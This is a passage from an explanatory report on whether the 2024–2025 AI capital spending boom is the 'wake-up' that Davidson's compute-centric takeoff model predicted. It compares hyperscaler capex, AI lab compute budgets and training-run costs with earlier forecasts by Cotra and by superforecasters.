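# Was the AI Capital Spending Boom of 2024–2025 the Wake-Up That Takeoff Models Predicted?

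## What is a wake-up in a model of AI takeoff, and how could this boom be one?

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from automating a modest share of mental work to automating all of it. Modellers generally assume that companies, investors and governments will at some point grasp what the technology could do, and that spending on it will then grow much faster. They call that point the wake-up. In 2024 and 2025 the largest technology companies raised their spending on data centres and AI chips so steeply that the boom looked like a wake-up. Whether it was one depends on the evidence in later sections and on the modellers' definition, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word.

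### Why a forecast of AI needs a forecast of spending

The most exact version of the wake-up is in the Full Takeoff Model, an economic simulation that Davidson (2023) described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. His unit is the cognitive task, meaning any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in what a leak looks like, choosing a plan, and deciding on the next hand movement. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could automate 20% of these tasks to when it could automate 100%. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

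To estimate when any of this might happen, forecasters mostly track compute, the amount of calculation that goes into an AI system. Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting it as they go, and more compute tends to produce a more capable model. The largest training run is the one that has used the most compute so far. In a 2020 forecast known as Bio Anchors, because it uses brains and evolution as reference points, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the algorithms of the time. Cotra then projected how that requirement would fall as algorithms improved and how the largest training run would grow, and looked for the year when the largest run would meet the requirement.

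Better algorithms and bigger runs have the same effect in this framework, so Davidson combines them into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. In his example, an operation run on 2025 software may be worth ten run on 2020 software. The three terms multiply, so doubling any one doubles the total. Suppose that in one year algorithms become twice as efficient, a dollar buys one and a half times as many operations, and the leading developer triples its budget. The largest run then grows ninefold, compared with threefold if the budget had stayed flat. Forecasters who date a milestone this way therefore need to estimate how spending will grow.

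Dollars are also the term that people can choose to change. Davidson splits them into the world's total spending on compute and the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest run. The total can grow only as fast as factories make chips. The fraction can rise much faster, because one company can take a larger share of the chips that already exist. The full *Takeoff speeds report* sets a practical ceiling on that fraction at about a tenth of the world's compute, and the headroom is the gap between the current fraction and the ceiling. Cotra had modeled spending as growing steadily until it levels off at a set share of the American economy. In Davidson's model, spending growth speeds up at some point, which he calls the wake-up.

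### The trigger in Davidson's model

He believes that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. In the early 2020s, annual investment in AI hardware and software was between a hundred and ten thousand times smaller than that. He expects the governments of powerful nations, the leaders of large technology companies, and militaries to notice AI's potential, at the latest when it is actually producing value on that scale. He thinks this will probably happen much earlier, once impressive demonstrations have made the potential plain. From then on, he expects investment to rise as quickly as it can until it reaches trillions of dollars a year.

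In the simulation, the wake-up is a switch. At each time step, the program calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate. When that share reaches 6%, investment starts growing faster. For example, the people and equipment in chip research grow at about 17% a year, up from about 4%. Growth also speeds up in spending on software research, the fraction of the world's chips used for the largest run, and the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. The 6% is Davidson's best guess, and he calls his estimates of investment growth "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

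The trigger is met when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could complete both within a year if they made it a priority. They don't have to have made those changes, so in principle the world could pass 6% with employment and output almost unchanged. "Automate" means that there must also be enough chips for AI to do the tasks at scale. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has not automated email until there are enough chips for it to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Davidson found that this condition seldom caused a delay, because by the time a developer can train a capable system, there are usually plenty of chips to run it on.

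A task's weight is its share of all the money people earned in 2020, so an hour of a surgeon's judgement counts for more than an hour of filing. Davidson fixes the year because automation changes what a task is worth. When machines do something in bulk, it becomes cheap and shrinks as a share of the economy, as food production did. If the weights were updated over time, tasks would count for less once AI had learned to do them.

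A companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, converts the share of tasks automated into money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it pays for human labour, so 6% of cognitive tasks is worth about $3 trillion a year and 1% is worth about $500 billion. Estimates of AI revenue in early 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson judged that AI could not then readily automate even 1%.

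The $3 trillion measures AI's capability by the wage bill for work it could take over. AI companies would collect only part of that sum, because customers take time to reorganise and competition between suppliers can push the price of an automated task far below the wage it replaces. The effect on total output could be larger than $3 trillion. Elsewhere in the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson assumes that workers whose tasks are automated move to the remaining tasks. Automating 20% of tasks then puts 25% more labour on each of the others (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25) and raises output by about a quarter, though he thinks this estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction. By the same calculation, automating 6% of tasks raises output by just over 6% (100 ÷ 94), or just over $6 trillion in a $100 trillion economy. As a measure of capability, the $3 trillion figure is accurate to within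 a factor of a few.

The wake-up comes at 6% and the takeoff starts at 20%, so they are different events. A reviewer of Davidson's work, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, suggested that the two could coincide by default, so that readers would have one fewer concept to track. The distinction matters for the boom of 2024 and 2025 because a wake-up could come years before a takeoff. Davidson's estimates of how long a takeoff lasts, with a median of about three years, count only from the 20% mark.

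### Capability and belief

The simulation's wake-up rule depends on what AI can do, but it is meant to capture a change in what people think. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical account of the simulation, charts the years in which people wake up to AI's economic potential and start to invest more. The equations don't represent what people think, so Davidson used the 6% threshold as a stand-in, assuming that investors would recognize AI's potential at about the time it emerged.

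He acknowledges in a footnote that the extra money could come from AI organisations reinvesting what their products earn, or from impressive demonstrations that attract outside investment, and that he modelled neither in detail. He also lists as a limitation that the framework doesn't explain why firms would choose to invest, and says it relies instead on "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after the wake-up.

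The omission matters because the two sources of money affect spending differently. If AI companies grow by reinvesting revenue, spending cannot run far ahead of what customers will pay for, and customers pay for AI that does something useful. Belief and capability then rise more or less together, as they do in the simulation. A demonstration changes what investors expect. They may pay today for tasks that they think AI will do in five years, so spending can leap while AI could readily automate only 1% or 2% of the work. The obvious candidate for such a demonstration is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. The footnote also leaves out a further source of money, the profits that hyperscalers made from advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services. These companies run the largest cloud data centres (above all Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), and their profits were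 large enough to finance a good deal of AI spending before AI had earned much and before they had to persuade any outsider.

A wake-up might have happened in two senses. In the capability sense, AI has passed the threshold at which it could readily do 6% of cognitive work. In the belief sense, the people who control large budgets have changed their minds about AI and are spending accordingly. Davidson wrote these as a single rule, so a simulated wake-up always satisfies both, but a real one might satisfy only one. Investors could invest heavily years before AI reaches the threshold, or AI could cross it while most firms were still unimpressed.

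Spending figures alone will not show whether a boom rests on real automation or only on belief in it. At 6% automation, AI still contributes little in the model. By Davidson's formulas, automating that share of tasks multiplies output by between 1.06 and 1.2, and the upper figure assumes an unlimited supply of AI workers. He estimates that AI's own labour matters more than growth in human investment only at about 25% of tasks for hardware and software research, and at about 45% for spending on compute. For some time after the trigger, then, the model's acceleration comes mostly from people and money. A boom based on belief alone would look much the same in company accounts at first, and would differ later, when AI did not contribute as much as the model predicts by then.

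### Three readings of the boom

The same reviewer asked Davidson to identify his model's earliest testable and surprising predictions, perhaps for around 2027, so that readers could start to judge whether to trust it. The reviewer also compared forecasting a takeoff to forecasting the industrial revolution from 1750. Investment is one of the few quantities in the model that outsiders can observe well before a takeoff, though its causes are harder to observe than its size. The rest of this report tests three interpretations of the investment boom.

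In an early wake-up, companies and investors grasped what AI might do and raised their spending beyond its previous path before AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. This requires a break in the growth rate of spending, because the dollar increases get larger even when the rate is constant. A budget that doubles every year, for example, adds $25 billion in one year and $200 billion three years later. The break must also come from a change in belief, since cheaper credit, a change in tax rules or a rise in chip prices could each change the growth rate too. Inferring the change in belief from the jump in spending, and then using it to explain the jump, would be circular. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as what executives told shareholders they were building for, what customers signed contracts for, and whether governments and militaries joined in. Another sign,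 based on Davidson's model, would be buyers taking every chip the factories can make, because he expects chip supply, more than willingness to pay, to limit investment after a wake-up.

A less dramatic explanation is that the boom may just be the growth expected before automation. Spending on AI was already rising fast before 2024, and the same trend may now be large enough to make headlines. This is consistent with Davidson's model, since he expected the cost of the largest training run to climb steeply through the 2020s even without a wake-up. The explanation would be more likely if the growth rate stayed steady through the supposed turning point or if spending kept pace with AI revenue. It would be less likely if spending accelerated sharply in a way that revenue and prices could not explain.

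Speculative overshoot means that companies spent more on AI than they will earn back from it before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Evidence of it appears only after the year of spending, as low revenue relative to the cost of the assets, write-downs, half-empty data centres, cancelled orders and falling rents for chips. A low return in the first year is weak evidence either way, because a data centre that opens in December has had little time to earn anything that year.

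Overshoot is compatible with either of the other two readings, because it concerns returns and they concern causes. An early wake-up can also be an overshoot if investors are right about what AI will eventually do but wrong about when, or about who will profit. Much of the $3 trillion could reach customers as lower prices and leave the builders with losses. Growth on an old trend can overshoot too, if demand slows while companies are still building to the trend. So neither a collapse in AI shares nor high profits would settle whether there had been a wake-up. Early wake-up and expected growth can't both be true of the same measure of spending over the same period, but they can be true of different measures. For example, capital spending might rise above its trend while the cost of the largest training run stayed on its own.

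### Four measures that do not compare

Most reporting on the boom uses capital expenditure, or capex, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres, servers and chips. Takeoff models instead forecast the cost or the compute of the largest training run. The market for AI chips and a laboratory's annual spending on compute fall between the two. These measures can differ greatly in size. According to figures Davidson collected for the early 2020s, the AI chip market was worth about $20 billion a year. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent about $1 billion a year in total, including salaries. The training run for PaLM, a large Google language model of 2022, cost about $10 million. Davidson also gives about $130 billion for semiconductor capex, but that is chipmakers' spending on their own factories, not cloud companies' spending on data centres.

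The same chips can appear in each figure. For example, a cloud company might build a data centre for $10 billion and rent all of it to an AI laboratory.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | Buildings, power equipment, servers and chips, in the year the company pays for them | $10 billion, once |
| Chip purchases | The chips alone | $6 billion, once |
| Laboratory's compute budget | Rent for training, experiments and serving users | $2.5 billion a year |
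| Cost of one training run | Rent for as long as the run lasts, here three months on the whole site | About $0.6 billion |

Adding up the column would count the same chips several times. The first and last rows differ sixteenfold only because they count different things. The rows also differ in timing. Capex comes first and rent follows over the life of the equipment, so a surge of building in one year may support training runs one or two years later.

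Capital spending can rise while spending on the largest training run stays flat or even falls. In Davidson's terms, spending on the largest run is the world's spending on compute multiplied by the fraction that goes into that run. If the world's spending triples but companies use most of the new chips to serve customers, and the fraction falls by two thirds, spending on the largest run does not change. That spending is the central quantity in a timeline model. The model's global total is also an imperfect match for AI capital spending because it does not separate AI chips from the rest of the world's computing, which Davidson counts as a weakness.

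Prices also complicate the comparison. Davidson tries to forecast real inputs (the number of chips, workers and machines, adjusted for quality) and deliberately excludes the higher prices that he expects a wake-up to bring. If the salaries of AI engineers double and their number stays the same, he counts no increase in investment, but company accounts record the extra spending. He notes that a buyer who wanted $100 billion of AI chips in 2022 could not have bought them at any ordinary price, because Nvidia, the leading supplier, had only about $10 billion in data-centre sales that year. An attempt to spend that much would have led partly to more compute and partly to higher prices.

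Davidson's growth rates need converting before they can be compared with the annual growth that companies report. His are instantaneous rates, which compound continuously, so a rate of 40% in his tables is a rise of 49% over a year.

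## How much was spent on AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025, and by whom?

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $251 billion on capex in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, up from roughly $155 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. Most of the increase probably paid for AI data centres, although no company publishes the exact share. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $24 billion on compute in 2025, much of it as rent to those four companies.

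### Capex from 2022 to 2025

Companies listed in the United States report their capex to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the annual figures from those filings. In *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, on the Platformonomics blog, Charles Fitzgerald counted by calendar year and added equipment acquired on finance leases. The table combines both sources.

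| Capex, $ billions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 84 | 135 |
| Microsoft | 29 | 41 | 76 | 118 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| **Four companies** | **155** | **154** | **251** | **416** |
| Oracle (year to May, cash only) | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |

The Microsoft figures for 2022 to 2024 are calculated from its 2025 total and the annual growth rates that Fitzgerald gives. Amazon's figures for 2022 and 2023 and Meta's for 2022 leave out leases, which added only about $1 billion each to Amazon's total in 2024 and Meta's in 2023. The columns do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

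The four companies' total capex barely changed between 2022 and 2023. Amazon cut its capex by $11 billion and Meta by about $3 billion, while Microsoft, which had a partnership with OpenAI, raised its own by 45%. Alphabet did not start increasing its spending faster until 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT came out. Fitzgerald takes this as a reminder that even experienced builders need a long time to increase their spending. All four companies spent more in 2024, when the total rose 63%, and again in 2025, when it rose 66%.

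Late in 2024 Microsoft slowed some construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that its capex would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. Its capex still grew 56% in 2025, the slowest rate of the four companies, while Meta's grew fastest, at 84%.

### Why published totals disagree

Estimates of AI infrastructure spending in 2025 range from about $376 billion to more than $500 billion, although most draw on the same filings. Analysts differ over which companies to include, which twelve months to treat as 2025, and whether to count leased equipment.

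Under a finance lease, a company gets its servers at once and pays for them over their useful life, so they do not count as a cash purchase when they arrive. Counting only cash purchases, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $293 billion in calendar 2025. Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022* gives $83 billion for Microsoft, which brings the four to $376 billion. Microsoft acquired another $29 billion of equipment on finance leases that year. Its definition of capex also includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for, which probably explains most of the remaining $6 billion of its $118 billion in the table.

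Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Wachter and Wachter assign each financial year to the calendar year in which it ends, so their 2025 figure for Microsoft covers July 2024 to June 2025 and leaves out the second half of 2025, when its spending was rising fast. As a result, they report $65 billion for Microsoft, and their total of $381 billion for five companies is lower than Fitzgerald's for four. They also state that Microsoft's cash figure already includes finance leases. This looks like a mistake, since Fitzgerald and the research group Epoch AI both add the leases separately.

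The total depends about as much on which companies are counted. Compare the Cloud reports $411 billion for 2025, which fits the cash purchases of the four companies plus about $35 billion for Oracle. Goldman (2026), in *Fortune*, reports about $410 billion for the four without Oracle, apparently using the companies' own definitions of capex, so the similarity is a coincidence. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* counts all five companies, includes new finance leases, and reports nearly $500 billion. MTN Consulting's *Hyperscale Market Tracker, 4Q25* covers a wider group and reports more than $500 billion.

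Even the wider totals leave some spending out. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Elon Musk's AI company xAI and four "neoclouds" (smaller companies that own data centres and rent out AI chips) spent another $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. Hyperscalers record the rent they pay neoclouds as an operating expense, so adding these sums to hyperscaler capex does not double-count any spending. Meta has also put a $27 billion data-centre project in Louisiana into a separate company, of which it owns 20%.

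Fitzgerald's four-company series is the most useful single measure because it follows calendar years, includes finance leases, and continues into 2026 on nearly the same basis. Later comparisons of capex use it unless they name another. The choice of measure affects the reported level of spending much more than its growth. Epoch AI found that capex by the five-company measure grew 72% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%.

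### Spending in 2026

The same four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was more than four fifths of their capex for all of 2024. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

At the end of October 2026 their guidance, meaning what they tell investors to expect, added up to $720–740 billion for the year:

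- Amazon expected about $220 billion.
- Alphabet expected $195–205 billion.
- Microsoft expected $170 billion.
- Meta expected $135–145 billion.

The range is 73% to 78% above 2025. The companies' January guidance, including an estimate for Microsoft, totaled about $640 billion, so they raised their plans during the year. Microsoft then lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, a sign of a supply shortage rather than doubts about AI. Amazon's guidance covers only cash purchases, so the total including leases could end the year higher. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect more capex in 2027.

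### How much of it was for AI

Executives attribute the growth in capex to AI on their earnings calls, but Epoch AI notes that the companies do not disclose exactly how much of it is for AI. Amazon comes closest, because it reports the capex of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), separately. AWS accounted for $96.5 billion of Amazon's $135 billion in 2025, and the other $38 billion went to the rest of the company, including its warehouses, trucks and satellites. Excluding that $38 billion, the four companies spent $378 billion. This is the most they could have spent on AI that year, since it still includes servers for Google Search, YouTube, Meta's social networks and ordinary cloud customers.

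One can make a lower estimate by counting only the growth since 2023, assuming everything else stayed constant. Compared with 2023, the four companies spent $97 billion more in 2024 and $262 billion more in 2025. At least $8 billion of the 2025 increase was growth in Amazon's spending outside AWS, which leaves about $254 billion.

This method could be wrong in either direction. The companies were already buying AI chips in 2023 and may have moved money to AI from other uses, in which case the growth since 2023 understates AI spending. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a surge in chip sales that year, measured by computing power, while the four companies' total capex did not rise. The growth may also overstate AI spending. Alphabet had held its capex down for a few years and skipped its usual replacement of old equipment, so part of its later increase may have been catching up. In January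 2025 Meta told investors that most of its capex that year would go to its "core business" (statement reproduced in Platformonomics, 2025). Meta listed generative AI separately from that business, although the systems that choose posts and advertisements are also a form of AI.

Reasonable working estimates of AI infrastructure spending are about $100 billion in 2024 and $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 40% and 60% of the four companies' capex. These are broadly compatible with MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, which found that 25 companies put 61% of their capex into technical infrastructure in the year to June 2025, up from 55% a year earlier. MTN's category covers computing and network equipment, power, cooling and fibre, for AI and other uses. It does not appear to include buildings, so its share of capex is not a strict upper limit on the AI share.

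About two thirds of the money spent on AI infrastructure goes to computing and networking equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, with about two thirds going to computing equipment and one third to buildings and power infrastructure. Alphabet reported a similar split in the third quarter of 2026, when 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking and 35% to data centres. Applying these shares to the estimate for 2025 gives about $165 billion for computing equipment and $85 billion for buildings and power. Spending on AI chips was less than $165 billion, because that figure also includes networking and ordinary servers. The split in any one year may also differ from the split for a finished campus, since developers must put up a building before they can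 fill it.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while the four companies' capex grew about 1.65-fold. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more work per dollar and AI has taken a larger share of budgets. In Davidson's formula, the growth in compute came partly from more operations per dollar and partly from more dollars.

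### What OpenAI and Anthropic spent on compute

AI laboratories rent most of their compute, and the hyperscalers are the largest sellers. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026), a working paper by Federal Reserve staff, describes three uses for this compute: running many small experiments to test new methods, training the new model in one large run, and answering customers' requests with the finished model (inference).

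| Compute spending, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | – | about 6 (from trend) | about 17 | about 50 (planned) |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | about 1.7 (from trend) | about 6.8 | 18.8 (first nine months) |

Epoch AI found that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI's audited accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, are consistent with that estimate. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion and that nearly half of this went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The match is approximate because OpenAI also buys compute elsewhere and may pay Microsoft for other things.

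*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has tripled each year and that Anthropic's has quadrupled, from $433 million in 2023. The figures for 2024 come from applying those rates. Quadrupling Anthropic's spending twice gives $6.9 billion for 2025, close to the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI calculated another way, from figures that the news site The Information reported near the end of that year. Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training its models. It also had $4.5 billion of revenue and kept 40% of that after the cost of serving customers, which was therefore $2.7 billion. Epoch assumed that this cost was all compute.

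By that estimate, Anthropic used about 60% of its 2025 compute budget to develop models and 40% to run them for customers. The $4.1 billion for development covers experiments as well as the final training of released models. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. If other laboratories are similar, the largest training run, which takeoff models forecast, uses a small part of a laboratory's budget.

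The $24 billion that the two laboratories spent in 2025 is about a tenth of the estimate for the four companies' AI capex. Their share of the chips may be different, because a year's rent covers only part of what the equipment cost. Epoch AI counts chips instead, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A separate Epoch AI analysis concluded that most AI compute probably did not go to frontier AI, the work of the five developers with the most resources. Much of it runs the hyperscalers' own products and the systems of other cloud customers.

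However, the labs' share is growing. Their compute spending has tripled or quadrupled every year, while hyperscaler capex has grown by roughly 60% to 80% a year. Sacra, a research company, reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026, with $9.9 billion of that in the third quarter. Davidson's model allows for such a shift in who uses the chips.

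### Money spent and money promised

The largest sums in news coverage of the boom are commitments to projects that companies hope to build over several years. The best-known example is Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. These sums become capital spending only as companies pay for the buildings and chips, and any part they cancel is never spent.

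Anthropic's share prospectus shows how far commitments can exceed current spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed $542–567 billion to future compute and infrastructure but had spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Contracts worth $417 billion start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and twenty years. The rest is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. In an amended filing a week later, Anthropic put its total commitments above $895 billion, most of them for infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) notes that about $448 billion of this falls due before the end of 2030. Spread over a little more than four years, that is over $100 billion a year, more than double Anthropic's annual spending rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter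 of 2026.

Totals for OpenAI are harder to pin down. The investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion in compute contracts that OpenAI signed in 2025, running through 2035. Parekh (2026), in a September newsletter post titled *AI*, put the figure at $750 billion. The two counts may cover different contracts or years, and companies also renegotiate. Neither count belongs in a record of 2025 spending, since OpenAI paid about $17 billion for compute that year.

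Hyperscalers such as Alphabet have also made commitments. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, according to Fitzgerald. Some of these overlap with the laboratories' commitments. Alphabet rents compute to Anthropic and has to buy the equipment first, so adding the two companies' commitments together would count some of the same data centres twice. A company that signs a ten-year contract expects to need the capacity, so commitments are useful evidence of what companies believe about future demand, but they are weak evidence of how much compute anyone had in 2024 or 2025.

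### The boom as a share of the economy

Based on Wachter and Wachter's figures for US gross domestic product (GDP), the four companies' capex was 0.6% of GDP in 2022, 0.9% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025. The guidance for 2026 amounts to about 2.3%. The estimated AI part of the 2025 spending was about 0.8% of US GDP. These ratios are approximate because the companies also build outside the United States. For comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s. The $416 billion spent in 2025 was about 0.4% of world output, which is somewhat over $100 trillion a year.

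In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist, adds up every buyer's spending inside the United States on data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment. By November 2026 the total was about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Because this includes ordinary office computers, Furman also estimated how far the spending had risen above its 2015–2022 trend. The excess began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026.

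Furman then ran the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy with and without the excess. In the simulation, the boom raised GDP in the third quarter of 2026 by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Imports explain most of the gap between 1.3% and 0.3%. When an American company buys a server made abroad, the purchase adds to investment, but national accounts subtract the same amount as an import because GDP measures only what a country produces. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra investment came from abroad, with shares of close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. About one percentage point of the 1.3 therefore raised production in other countries. Trade data suggest that the true import share could be higher, which would make the effect on US GDP smaller.

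The boom in AI companies' shares also increased demand in the rest of the economy. Data centres and the share boom together raised GDP by about 0.6% in the simulation. The model assumes that the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back activity such as house building. Furman warns that this is one model and that a full answer would need several approaches.

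A year earlier, Furman had published a calculation that seemed to show a far larger effect. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports Furman's finding that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been just 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in data centres and information-processing technology. The 2025 calculation removed this investment from the growth figures and left everything else unchanged, including the imports that the investment had drawn in. The 2026 simulation also estimates how imports and interest rates would have differed without the boom.

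As the boom grew, US private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on factories fell 22% in a year after adjusting for construction costs. Furman's estimate also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which is where the effects of automation would appear. He sees some signs of such gains, but calls them debatable and "not large".

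## Did spending outrun the forecasts made before the boom?

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) and Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) made numerical forecasts of AI spending before the boom. Companies then built data centres and bought AI chips faster than Davidson expected even after a wake-up. But the cost of the largest training run was probably lower in 2025 than Cotra had predicted, and it grew at about the pace Davidson expected without a wake-up. Both forecasts were most wrong about algorithms, which improved far faster than either had assumed.

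### Cotra's path for the largest training run

Cotra's spending path starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025. Spending on the largest run then doubles about every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, after which it grows with the economy, at about 3% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts the 1% threshold at $233 billion, using US GDP in 2021. Reaching it from $1 billion takes almost eight doublings, so the path reaches the threshold in about 2045.

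Cotra found the growth rate by working backwards, as Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. She estimated how much companies would pay for an entire project to build a transformative model, and how much of that would go on compute for the final training run. These estimates implied that spending would double every two years from 2025 to 2040, then grow more slowly as it neared the cap, which she based on national megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

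Developers seldom publish what a training run costs, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $50 million to train GPT-4 in 2022 and about $400 million to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. That is an eightfold rise in roughly two and a half years, or 2.3-fold a year. The earlier trend was similar. Epoch AI found that the cost of training runs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) between 2009 and July 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.3-fold to 3.6-fold. Its later estimate for frontier models alone is 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

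On these figures, the largest run at the start of 2025 cost less than half the $1 billion that Cotra forecast. Her conservative alternative, $300 million, was closer, and in 2022 she had already become less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a run by 2025. Her original forecast may still be right, because it covered the largest run of any kind, including runs for models that developers never release. In 2020 she guessed that the largest runs overall were two to eight times as expensive as the largest published ones.

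Cotra forecast computing power much more accurately than spending. In 2020 she assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025, so a $1 billion training run would use 4 × 10²⁶. Researchers at Epoch AI have since described a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations as about 500 times the largest so far, which puts the largest at about 4 × 10²⁶, almost exactly the size she predicted. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Cotra had overestimated spending and underestimated compute per dollar, and the two errors cancelled.

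In 2022 she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar buys, raising it almost tenfold to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Newer chips did two to three times as much work as her reference chip, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were keeping their chips busier than she had assumed. At the new price, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million. Estimates for the largest run of early 2025 therefore range from about $100 million to $400 million, all below the path she forecast.

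Cotra expected a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and a $1 billion run in 2025. That meant growth of about 2.2-fold a year, close to what happened. From 2025 she expected growth to fall to between 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold a year. Growth in the budgets that pay for training runs has not slowed in this way. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still put the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold. If the cost of the largest run kept rising 2.4-fold a year from $400 million, it would reach 1% of US GDP in about 2032, more than a decade earlier than Cotra expected.

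Total spending has already passed that level. The four largest hyperscalers' capex was 1.4% of US GDP in 2025, but the largest training run cost about a thousandth as much. The difference between buying equipment and renting it explains some of the gap, but nowhere near all of it. Companies could have afforded a far larger run, but they spread the money over many uses. Epoch AI estimated that a US government project could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, even allowing for limits on electricity, if it pooled private AI compute and raised total investment to the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme took at its peak.

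### What other forecasters expected

Cotra's $1 billion looks too high in hindsight, but in 2022 many careful forecasters expected a far lower figure. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT came out. Its organisers asked superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, how much the largest AI experiment would cost. About 30 of them answered, and their median for the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their forecasts for later years imply that the cost would double only every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050.

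GPT-4 probably passed the first figure in the year of the forecast, and GPT-4.5 probably passed the second 25 years early. Hadshar reports that many superforecasters estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra asked what a transformative model would be worth to a company. The tournament's experts, most of whom worked on risks other than AI, came about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's figures than the superforecasters did.

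Cotra's model gave a 46% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be available by 2050 with her own inputs, and about 20% with the superforecasters' median inputs. The growth rate of spending on the largest training run accounted for more of this difference than any other input. The superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra about algorithmic progress, though. They expected the compute needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years, while she expected it to take 2 to 3.5 years. Their question concerned a single image-recognition test, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

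### Davidson's growth rates and the boom

Davidson's later forecast gave growth rates before and after a wake-up. The table shows these rates as yearly multiples (1.25 means a rise of 25% a year) and compares them with actual growth.

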